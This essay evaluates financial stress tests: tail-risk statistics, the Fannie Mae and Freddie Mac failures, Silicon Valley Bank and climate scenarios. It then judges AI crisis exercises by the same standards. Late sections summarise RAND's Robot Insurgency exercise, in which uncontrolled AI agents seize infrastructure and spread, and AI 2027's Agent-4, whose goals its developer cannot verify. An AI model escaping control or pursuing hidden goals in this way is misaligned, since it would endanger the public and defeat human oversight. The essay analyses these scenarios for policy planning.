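The projected losses deserve little weight. They depend on an assumption that share prices fall by 3.5% for each percentage point of lost growth. When Soleimani tried to estimate that relationship from 43 quarters of US data, the result had the wrong sign.

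Most of the evidence here suggests that such tools repeat familiar stories rather than widen the range. GPT chose recessions of similar depth for very different economies. Its ten most harmful scenarios all came from a single template, about financial trouble spreading from emerging markets, and the set would have lacked these worst cases if Soleimani had not written it. In a second run with the same settings, 43% of the titles changed but the ten most frequently named industries stayed the same. Soleimani warns that if many institutions use similar models and prompts, their scenarios may be far more alike than the varied wording suggests. Banks could then prepare for the same few crises and overlook the same others.

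The experiment did not test imagination fairly, however, because the templates fixed the type of crisis in advance, both models were small, and Soleimani had turned off GPT's step-by-step reasoning. A better test would give a stronger model only the failure, such as five days without payments, and ask what could cause it. The bank could then count how many causes were new to its own managers. It should count causes rather than stories, because 50 stories that depend on the same software flaw describe only one cause.

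## Missing tails, and what past stress tests failed to include

A bank that has found a possible cause of failure still has to estimate how much it could lose. Past records are a good guide to ordinary losses but a poor one to the extreme losses that could ruin the bank, because those are rare. A loss that occurs on one trading day in 1,000 should appear about once in four years, but more than a third of four-year records will not contain it.

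Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Instead of fitting one curve to all the data, the analyst picks a high threshold, ignores everything below it and studies how far the remaining losses exceed it. Statisticians proved in the 1970s that, for a very wide range of distributions, these excesses follow nearly the same type of curve once the threshold is high enough. They call it the generalised Pareto distribution. If X is the loss and u is the threshold, then

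P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The left side is the chance that a loss already above the threshold exceeds it by more than y. The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. A higher shape ξ makes the chance fall more slowly as y grows, which gives the distribution a fatter tail. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which falls quickly. When ξ is 0.5 or more, the distribution has no finite standard deviation, so the distances used in the worst-case search are no longer meaningful.

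Suppose 5% of daily losses exceed the threshold and the scale is 1. Only 2% of those losses are larger than the 1-in-1,000 loss, so solving the formula for y gives (50^ξ − 1)/ξ. The table shows the result for three values of the shape ξ, along with results for milder and rarer losses.

| Shape ξ | 1-in-100 loss, above the threshold | 1-in-1,000 loss | 1-in-10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
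| 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 27.3 | 179 |

The three shapes give similar estimates for losses that the bank has a few times a year. But for the 1-in-1,000 loss, the highest estimate is almost five times the lowest, and for the 1-in-10,000 loss it is more than fourteen times the lowest.

Four years of daily data leave about 50 losses above the threshold. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of those losses. If the true shape is 0.5, the error is 0.21, and a 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which includes every row of the table. Halving the error takes sixteen years of data, and the bank's business will probably have changed by then. The problem is worse for economic statistics, because 60 years of quarterly figures leave only 12 observations above the threshold. A lower threshold would supply more observations, but the theory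 is less accurate there.

### What a calm decade hid

In *Why banks failed the stress test*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared the decade before the financial crisis with much longer British records. The standard deviation of monthly share returns was 4.1% in both the calm decade and a series that starts in 1693, so an analyst who checked only the standard deviation would have found nothing odd. But kurtosis, which measures how fat the tails of extreme returns are, was 3.8 in the calm decade and 62.3 over the three centuries.

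Haldane then worked out how this would affect the price of insurance against falling shares. A seller who relied on the calm decade would have charged about 45% too little for cover against any fall, and nearly 90% too little for cover that paid out only after prices had halved, a fall that could bankrupt the seller.

Output figures had a similar gap. UK rules required banks to simulate a one-in-25-year shock. As of 2007, the largest fall in output in the previous 25 years was 1.4%, but in the record back to 1857, the average one-in-25-year shock was a fall of 3.8%.

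Longer records only partly solve this problem. Alfaro and Drehmann object in *Macro stress tests and crises* that long records ignore how much economies and banks have changed, and they question whether data from colonial America can describe a modern banking system. Designers have to choose between a recent record with few disasters and a long one that includes data from different economies.

### Three ways to leave something out

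When a stress test misses the tail, it applies too small a shock to the right variable. A test can also leave out a risk factor, because no variable represents the danger or because the variable moves only in a harmless direction. Or it can leave out how people's reactions to the first losses change the total. A larger shock fixes only the first of these faults. Extreme value theory can help choose the size of that shock, but it can't help with a variable that nobody measured.

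The three faults are easy to confuse afterwards because each produces losses larger than the test predicted. Separating them requires rebuilding the test and correcting one fault at a time, which researchers have done for one of the worst failures.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In mid-2008 the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American home loans. From 2002 their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. Both companies comfortably passed for 24 consecutive quarters. Three prominent economists had concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and it eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

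*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen) rebuilds the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had assumed that house prices would follow the path they took in Texas and nearby states between 1984 and 1993, a fall of 11%, but national prices fell 18% after 2006. Prices in OFHEO's path also rose 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default.

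The small shock was only part of the problem. When Frame and colleagues gave OFHEO's model the true path of house prices and interest rates, it still predicted a two-year default rate of only about 0.5%. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. The law required OFHEO to publish the whole model, which made changes cumbersome and may explain why it made none.

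The original test would have shown that the minimum capital for these guarantees was inadequate only in the third quarter of 2008, when the companies were already collapsing. In the corrected versions, the warning would have come three quarters earlier with either the true fall in house prices or an updated model. With both, and with factors such as local unemployment added to the model, it would have come in late 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

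Designers should treat an outdated model as a fourth fault, because they can choose a severe enough shock and the right variables and still get the losses badly wrong. OFHEO had included house prices and the size of each loan, but the link between them and defaults had changed.

OFHEO also left out the companies' own behaviour, because its test covered only the loans they already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Without new loans, even the improved test with the true house prices implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. But leaving them out assumes that the companies will buy no more loans, which is unlikely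 in a housing boom.

### Bank tests before 2008

Before the crisis, central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had tested many banking systems against recessions, falls in property prices and sharp moves in exchange rates. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) wrote in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* that they knew of no such test that had identified the dangers building up. On 19 August 2008, the IMF reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three largest banks collapsed within two months.

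Alfaro and Drehmann examined whether stress test designers could have found severe enough shocks in the data they had. For each of 43 banking crises since 1974, they fitted a simple model of output growth to the figures available beforehand. They used the model's worst past error as the shock and compared the resulting slump with the real one. The simulated slump was milder than the real one in 67% of cases, including all 11 crises that began in 2007 or 2008. It was milder in 83% of the crises that followed strong growth, when a warning would have been most useful, but in only 36% of those that followed three years of weak growth.

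Banks tested small shocks partly because they lacked data, but also because of their incentives, which better data would not have changed. Haldane recalls a seminar at which officials asked bankers why their tests were so modest. One replied that nobody had an incentive to show managers a severe test, because in a shock that severe the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

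Tests also lacked the right risk factor for new products. Banks held securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans. These securities had no history of crises, so analysts commonly treated them like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues repeated this method with an extreme shock. They applied the highest default rates ever recorded for corporate bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and cut the price of the surviving bonds by three times their worst yearly loss since 1990. Except for the top-rated securities, actual prices still did much worse than the test implied, because corporate bonds depend on different borrowers.

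Most tests counted only the first round of losses. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, falling asset prices and a shortage of funding made each other worse, and banks that tightened lending threatened to weaken the economy further. As a rough indication of how much this interaction matters, Haldane reports that risk estimates for the typical large UK bank were about 40% higher when the calculation assumed that other banks were in trouble too, and almost doubled for some banks.

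Borio and colleagues think missing reactions are the deepest weakness, because in an unstable system a shock of ordinary size can cause a collapse. Weak or volatile growth preceded only slightly more than half of the 43 crises in the sample. A model without reactions can reproduce such a collapse only if the designer makes the first shock enormous, and then managers will call it implausible. Before the crisis, for example, the rate at which banks lent to one another was usually 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points above a standard benchmark. During the crisis the gap exceeded 3 points, which hardly anyone would have taken seriously as a scenario in 2006.

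### A pandemic and a run

In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a scenario in which US unemployment climbed to 10% by the third quarter of 2021. Actual unemployment passed that level within two months, so the scenario's shock was too small and far too slow. The test also lacked a risk factor for the pandemic itself.

Yet the large American banks survived, and their loan losses were much lower than a test with 10% unemployment would suggest. Besides the pauses on loan payments, the government sent households money and the Federal Reserve supported the markets. Designers usually leave such support out of their tests. Here that omission made the test too harsh, which roughly offset a shock that was too mild. The banks' survival is therefore weak evidence that the tests had prepared them.

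The Federal Reserve added three pandemic scenarios in June 2020, with unemployment peaking at between 15.6% and 19.5%. Under these scenarios, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.0% to between 7.7% and 9.5%. This fits Borio and colleagues' view that stress tests work better during a crisis than before one, because by then everybody knows what to test and takes the scenario seriously.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed in March 2023 for a different reason. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. Between March 2022 and February 2023 the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 4.5%, and the bonds lost value. Customers noticed, and on 9 March they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to take out another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators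 closed it that morning.

The main scenarios in the Federal Reserve's 2022 and 2023 tests were deep recessions in which short-term interest rates stayed at or fell to almost zero. The tests included interest rates but moved them in the direction that would have helped this bank. A deeper recession would not have improved the tests, because it would have given the designers even more reason to keep rates low. The danger of high rates was well known. Mokinski's 2017 scenario search for German banks, for example, had given most weight to high short-term rates.

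Including a rise in interest rates might not have been enough either. Frame and colleagues describe a 1992 law that made OFHEO test a rise of at least six percentage points in the ten-year rate, but never to more than 175% of its recent average. That cap makes the tested shock small when recent rates are low. At the end of 2021 the average was about 1.5%, so the same rule would have capped the tested rate at roughly 2.6%. The actual rate passed 4% in October 2022.

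The scenarios left out reactions like the run, and a test of capital alone probably would not have revealed the risk. The bank's CET1 ratio was about 12% at the end of 2022, because losses on its bonds did not count against its capital as long as it kept the bonds. The Federal Reserve was also not due to include the bank in its stress tests until 2024, so even a better scenario would have been applied to it too late.

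### Climate change, and a damage estimate that did not last

In each of these cases the economy had been through something similar. Climate scenarios are the closest financial supervisors have come to testing a shock with no precedent, because no modern economy has experienced the warming expected later this century. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes the scenarios that many of its members use.

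The losses depend on a damage function, an equation that converts changes in climate into lost output. Until 2024 the network used one based only on average temperatures. NGFS (2024) replaced it with an equation by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, who had published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature* that April. Their equation also covers rainfall and variation in temperature, and lets a climate shock reduce output for up to ten years.

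The change roughly tripled the projected losses. Under current policies, the loss of world output in 2050 rose from 5% to 15%, and in the scenario with the fastest emissions cuts it rose from 2% to 7%. These losses are relative to a hypothetical world without climate change, and output still grows in every scenario. The network attributes most of the increase to the lasting effects of each shock. So an assumption about how fast economies recover, which is hard to check even for past weather, mattered more than the additional climate data.

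In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the paper. One found errors in Uzbekistan's economic data for 1995 to 1999, which disproportionately influenced the results, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised*. The critics also argued that neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so the data contain less independent information than the paper assumed and the estimates are less certain. Townhall, a conservative American site, reports the critics' finding that leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%.

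The researchers told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. After they corrected the data and method, the projected loss of world income by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, Fox News reported. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They plan to submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

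The NGFS first told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, it asked them to take the retraction into account and promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026 (NGFS, 2025). Its list of publications included no replacement by 19 October.

The shifts from 19% to 17% and from 62% to 23% are for different dates and come from different corrections, so they do not contradict each other. The smaller shift suggests that the central estimate for mid-century may change little. The larger shift is more troubling for a stress tester, because a global result should not depend so heavily on five years of figures from one country. This is the same problem as with the 50 daily losses, and here nobody can wait for more data.

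Pielke, in *Too Big to Fail*, quotes critics who ask why the network relied on a single paper when another study had tried 800 plausible damage functions and got results ranging from large benefits to large losses. Others think the estimates are too low. Carbon Tracker, in *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, objects that the scenarios make damage smooth and gradual. The network says it leaves out migration and tipping points (thresholds beyond which parts of the climate change abruptly), both of which could increase losses. It also leaves out long-term adaptation, which would reduce losses.

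The network's statement on the retraction describes its scenarios as illustrations of plausible pathways, not forecasts. That is a fair defence of a scenario's assumptions about policy, but not of its damage function, which is a claim about cause and effect that evidence can contradict. The network could have avoided much of the trouble by publishing losses under several damage functions. Banks would then have seen, before relying on any one figure, that the choice of function changed the 2050 loss by ten percentage points.

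### Do stress tests give false comfort?

Borio and colleagues argue that stress tests before 2008 were part of the problem because they gave policymakers and investors "a false sense of security". They see this failure as systematic. During a boom, profits are high and few borrowers default, so banks look strongest on paper when they have taken the most risk. *No Stress II*, a critique of the Bank of England's 2014 and 2015 tests, likewise argues that they offered "false comfort" about a highly vulnerable banking system.

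Defenders reply that capital is useful whatever scenario led a bank to raise it. The imaginary bank finished its adverse scenario with £11 billion of capital, 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If the hurdle were 11% instead of 7%, it would need another £1.1 billion. That money would absorb losses from a pandemic or a cyberattack just as well as from the recession in the scenario.

This reply works only if the test makes banks hold more capital than they otherwise would. It often does today: Anderson writes in *Stress Testing and Macroprudential Regulation* that passing the annual test is the binding requirement for most large banks in the United States and Europe. OFHEO's test did not have this effect on Freddie Mac. Between 2003 and 2007 it required the company to hold less than 2.0% in capital, while a simpler legal minimum already required between 3.0% and 4.5%. Freddie Mac gained a reputation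 for safety from the test without having to raise any money. Silicon Valley Bank is a different exception, because it had a respectable capital ratio but ran out of cash.

A stress test can also predict losses well and still require too little capital. Acharya, Engle and Pierret, in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared official tests in the United States and Europe with a simple method based on market prices. The projected losses were similar, but the official tests required less capital, a gap the researchers attribute to the risk weights that regulators assign to assets.

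The best evidence that a test can justify confidence comes from early 2009, when US supervisors tested the 19 largest banks during the financial crisis. Frame and colleagues report that most observers found the results credible and that uncertainty about the banks fell. They add that the Treasury had offered capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise the money privately. Supervisors could therefore publish bad results without causing the weak banks to fail. Without such an offer, supervisors have a reason to prefer scenarios that every bank survives.

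Defenders also claim that stress tests produce knowledge. When UK authorities asked banks to run a common scenario during the crisis, some replied that a new test would take months. Haldane concluded that those banks had been using stress tests to satisfy the regulator rather than to manage risk. A bank that has to run tests regularly must at least collect the data and learn what it owns, even if the scenario never happens. Borio and colleagues, who are critical of stress tests, agree that they expose gaps in data and give economists, risk managers and supervisors a common language. The evidence for these benefits is mostly testimony from people who run or study the tests, and it is hard to say how many losses the knowledge has prevented.

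One way to limit false comfort is to publish each result with a list of what the test left out. OFHEO's list would have included every mortgage the companies had yet to buy. But such caveats may not be enough. Alfaro and Drehmann note that the IMF very carefully pointed out the possible shortcomings of its models before the crisis, and the tests still reassured people.

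## AI scenarios and crisis exercises so far, judged by the standards of finance

Central banks, governments and research groups have already written many scenarios for AI failures, and officials have acted some of them out. Few of the designers set out to build a stress test, and an exercise can teach officials a lot without producing a number. But anyone who wants to use these scenarios to decide what to spend money on needs to know how they compare with the ones banks use. Five questions cover most of what financial practice asks for:

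1. Do the designers state how severe the shock is, in figures or against a past event?
2. Do they give a reason to think it plausible, beyond the fact that the story hangs together?
3. Do they trace the causes from the shock to the harm?
4. Does anyone measure the outcome?
5. Would anyone decide differently if the outcome were different?

The Bank of England's 2025 test of banks meets all five standards. Readers can compare its paths with figures from the global financial crisis, its story runs from disrupted trade to bad loans, and a bank whose capital ratio fell too far could have been required to raise more capital. Other financial exercises do less well. The ECB measured its reverse stress test carefully but will not use the results to change its capital guidance, and the Cambridge team relied on a scale it had devised itself to show that its database disaster was a one-in-100 event.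 An AI scenario can therefore miss one or two of the standards and still do as well as some respected financial exercises.

The last question is the easiest to fudge, because nearly every exercise ends with recommendations. Officials who take part in a fictional AI crisis and conclude that governments should prepare for AI crises would probably have concluded the same however the exercise went.

### What Parliament asked for and what the Bank of England has planned

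In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. The Committee, which scrutinises the UK's financial authorities, also accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance.

Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for AI, because nobody knows how fast it will improve or spread. Bank staff were already analysing the range of economic and market outcomes that AI could plausibly produce, and would use the results to make sure the Bank's wider stress tests covered them. They were also adding AI scenarios to cyber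 and operational tests, and running simulations with foreign counterparts to see whether AI trading agents might herd. According to Breeden, financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly.

Breeden thus promised scenarios that would feed into other tests, not a single AI test with its own result. One argument for this approach is that AI could hurt banks through unemployment, share prices or cyberattacks, and the Bank's ordinary tests already have variables for the first two. The drawback is that outsiders may not be able to tell how much of a scenario's severity comes from AI, or whether that amount is enough.

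A month earlier, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) had reported that the Bank planned to war-game a full-blown AI shock, amid fears of vast job losses. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the Bank would consider adding the results to its bank stress tests, to capture a surge in defaults by households and companies.

Such a test would follow a familiar causal chain, from lost jobs to unpaid loans. Its least reliable part would be the model that converts unemployment into losses, because analysts estimate it from past recessions. If AI mainly displaced well-paid office workers, the people who defaulted might owe more than the usual defaulter, say 50% more. With the same unemployment figure and number of defaults as in its adverse scenario, the imaginary bank would then lose £7.5 billion on its loans instead of £5 billion, and its capital ratio would end at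 7.7% instead of 10%. OFHEO's test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went wrong in a similar way, because the relationship between two variables had changed.

### An exercise in which AI disappoints

The Bank already includes AI in one exercise, but that exercise concerns a different danger. It is the UK's second system-wide exercise and examines private markets, where investment funds lend to and buy companies outside the stock exchange. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), participants face a scenario in which a global supply and geopolitical shock leads to a deep recession, AI companies lose value and AI development is held back. The Bank wants to find out how far credit to the economy would shrink, and expects to finish in 2027.

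This is a sensible thing to test, because a collapse in AI valuations would reach many ordinary investors. Dow Jones reports the Bank's estimate that large technology firms' AI-related bonds will make up about 8% of all bonds issued in 2026 by companies with good credit ratings. But the scenario assumes that AI progresses more slowly than investors hoped, so its results can't be used to predict the effects of a jump in AI capabilities. The AI losses also coincide with a recession and a supply shock. Unless the Bank runs the scenario again without the AI losses, the results will not show how much of the damage AI caused.

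The Bank has made no decision about its next system-wide exercise. Claims Journal, citing three unnamed people, reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option under discussion, though one of the three stressed that there were other options. This affects how to judge the Bank's answer to Parliament, because the Committee asked for tests of market shocks and one built around AI is still only a possibility.

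### From capital to interrupted services

The Bank's firmer plans concern cyberattacks and outages. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a body of UK financial firms and authorities, organised the October 2026 simulation of a failing cloud provider. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) describes a real outage on 20 October, when a power problem in one of Google Cloud's London zones disrupted banks, courts and websites across the country. The app and cards of Revolut, a financial technology company, were still not fully working at 5pm. Monzo, a rival, has built a completely separate backup bank for this kind of event.

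An outage like this gives scenario designers a known cause, a duration and a list of affected firms, evidence that most AI scenarios lack. It lasted hours, so it is weak evidence of what five days without payments would do, but a designer who starts from it has to justify only the longer duration. Neely thinks regulators should ask how a failure in a single zone reached so many banks at once. They now have more power to do so. The Treasury Committee had wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would put them under the financial regulators' direct oversight. No providers had been designated by April, but by Neely's account four global cloud providers have been under the regime since 13 July.

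The December exercise will test only how the authorities coordinate. The 2027 operational stress test is more ambitious. Business Quarter reports that it will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services. According to the trade body UK Finance, the Bank's AI scenarios for operational tests are likely to emphasise simultaneous disruption at many firms and less time to respond. Designers could quantify both by specifying how many firms lose a service and how many hours they have before the attackers strike again, then measure how long each firm takes to recover. If the Bank does this and sets a maximum recovery time in advance, the test would meet all five standards.

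The evidence that these scenarios are plausible is respectable but indirect. In a Bank of England speech, Oakes cited a count of more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in the UK in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. That count covers the whole economy and does not separate out attacks that used AI. Business Quarter reports a survey by the Bank and the FCA in which 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The firms know their own systems well, but the survey measured expectations, and "moderate" can describe a wide range of impacts. Neither figure helps much in choosing between a scenario with three firms out of action and one with thirty.

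The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 in August that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). But most of the international work that Breeden lists is guidance. The Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, is working on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and a G7 group is studying AI and cybersecurity. The ECB's reverse stress test came closer to testing such failures, but it did not count operational problems such as cyberattacks towards the loss of capital.

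### RAND's rogue agents

Governments have mostly used tabletop exercises. RAND runs a series for American officials in which 10 to 16 players act as members of the National Security Council and advise the president. Each session takes two hours and needs no preparation. The players get a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, debate what to do, and then learn how the crisis has developed.

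*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories for unknown reasons.

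Of the 50 players across the four groups, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, eleven of the twelve players were analysts, nine of them junior, while the last run had only officials.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the agent spread. The government could hardly do both, so the players thought it very important to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that the attacker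 might have entered.

The conclusion about attribution seems right, but the four matching runs are weaker evidence for it than they might appear. The designers withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players how to respond without it, so it would have been surprising if any group had decided that attribution did not matter. All four groups faced the same design, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to four.

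The players' ignorance of practical matters is more informative, because the designers did not write it into the story. Every group wanted to shut down dangerous machines, but the players doubted that the government could do it selectively, or at all. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They asked what their own emergency measures would do to the economy, and nobody could give them an estimate. A stress tester's model would be useful here. Even a rough figure for the cost of a day without autonomous vehicles, or without a particular payment network, would have let the players compare the harm from the attack with the harm from their own response.

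Judged by the five tests, Robot Insurgency has a clear starting severity of 26 deaths, but its second turn has no scale. On plausibility, Smith and colleagues argue that people regularly discuss loss of control over AI as a national security risk, and that the damage could be very large even though it is unclear how it would come about. These are good reasons to care about the risk, but they are little evidence that this version of it could happen. The scenario starts in the middle of the causal chain, with the agents already at large, so most of the discussion was about response rather than prevention.

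No one measured an outcome either. Notetakers recorded what the players said, and analysts later picked out the issues that seemed to determine the players' decisions. RAND plans to repeat the scenario with changes, for example by giving players a fast way to identify the attacker. The repeats could work something like an experiment if the designers keep everything else fixed and decide beforehand what to record, such as how long each group takes to agree on a response. In the first four runs, they adjusted the scenario slightly as they went along.

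### A virus, a national champion and five futures

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, describes ten runs of a scenario called Viral Uplift with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, causing a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict the models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest-ranked capability was better surveillance for new diseases, with early warning.

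That recommendation holds however either dispute is resolved, and even if AI is not involved, because early warning would help just as much against a natural outbreak. The imaginary bank's managers reasoned the same way when they considered a backup that would protect payments against several causes of failure. This makes the recommendation robust, but it also means the AI part of the story had little influence on it. To learn whether AI makes surveillance more valuable, the designers would have to run the same pandemic with a natural virus and compare the results.

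RAND's European exercises are its most useful on the question of when to act. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. They based the material on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

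In the first turn, criminals use a frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has funded the fictional company behind the model and promoted the company as a national champion, so ministers who act against it have to admit a mistake and damage a strategic asset. Ministers also depend on the company's account of the risks, because the state cannot test the model independently. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone can download and run, so any leverage the government had over FlowGPT's developer is now useless.

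The causal chain is well made, because it gives each actor a motive and the second turn removes the remedy that most players would have chosen in the first. The exercise also showed that the players had no agreed point at which AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They lacked an equivalent of the hurdle rate, the minimum ratio that banks must meet in a stress test. Supervisors set that ratio before the test because it is much harder to agree on one afterwards, when everybody can see which banks would fail. The players would have needed a similar threshold, such as a number of hospitals or payment firms out of action for a given number of hours.

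The Canadian government and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, took a broader approach at a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed scenarios for the world in 2030. The organisers varied how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier.

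| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, mostly under its users' control | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
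| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

The responses differ from row to row, which is a strength. A government that prepared only for the first row would speed up adoption, which could make matters worse in the second. But the workshop did not set out to show which row a country is in, or what evidence should move it to another. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for this. For example, they suggest that officials revise plans that assume slow progress once AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once AI automates more than half of AI research.

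The organisers picked these five scenarios because they illuminate neglected risks, and they openly set aside how likely each one is. That suits a workshop meant to widen people's thinking, but it leaves little basis for judging plausibility. Five rates of progress, high or low control, and many, several or one leading developer make 30 combinations, and the workshop covered only a few of them. The scenarios also describe an end state more than how the world gets there, and the causal links they do include can be odd. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give a global cyber disaster as one possible cause of the stall, yet they expect rapid economic growth in that scenario. A model of the kind bank supervisors use, which keeps the variables consistent, would have exposed this tension.

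### AI 2027 as a forecast

The most detailed written scenario, AI 2027 by the AI Futures Project, has the opposite strengths. It follows a chain of events step by step. In its version of 2027, an American company called OpenBrain is using an AI system, Agent-4, that makes its research 50 times faster, but the company cannot tell whether Agent-4 shares its goals. OpenBrain may lose control of the system if it continues, but stopping would give up its lead to a Chinese rival that is two months behind.

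AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes AI 2027 as a "descriptive forecast". Events can prove a forecast wrong, so AI 2027 has to meet a different standard from a bank's scenario. Its crisis takes place in 2027, so nobody can score that part yet. How well it predicts the earlier, milder steps will be only weak evidence about the crisis, because the later steps are the least like anything that has happened. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that the whole field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose methods work.

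The AI Futures Project notes that even a best guess about the future may not be very likely, and that writing a scenario in painstaking detail can lead its authors to overestimate its chances. It also points out that a story cannot easily show which steps its authors are sure of. A sentence such as "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward to read. Footnotes and supplements can help, but a network like Rebonato's would work better because it would show how much each doubtful link affects the ending.

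### Testing a policy by writing its success story

The same post proposes a use for scenarios that depends less on how probable they are. In "scenario scrutiny", someone who recommends a policy has to write a plausible story in which that policy makes things go well. At every step the writer asks what happens next and whether each government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. The method resembles a reverse stress test, except that the writer starts from a success.

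The AI Futures Project gives several examples of weaknesses that writing a scenario can expose. A plan to retrain workers may be based on earlier waves of automation, but in a story where AI can do every kind of office work, the writer has to say which jobs the retrained workers will take and how soon AI will be able to do those too. A plan to "win the race" against China has to include what the winner does with a year's lead. Liability law might keep some risky products from reaching the public, but it has no obvious role when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

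The best evidence for the method is that it once changed its inventors' minds. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause in their next scenario, but realised while writing it that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, which became one of their actual policy priorities. Many of the exercises described above offer no example of a recommendation that the exercise itself reversed.

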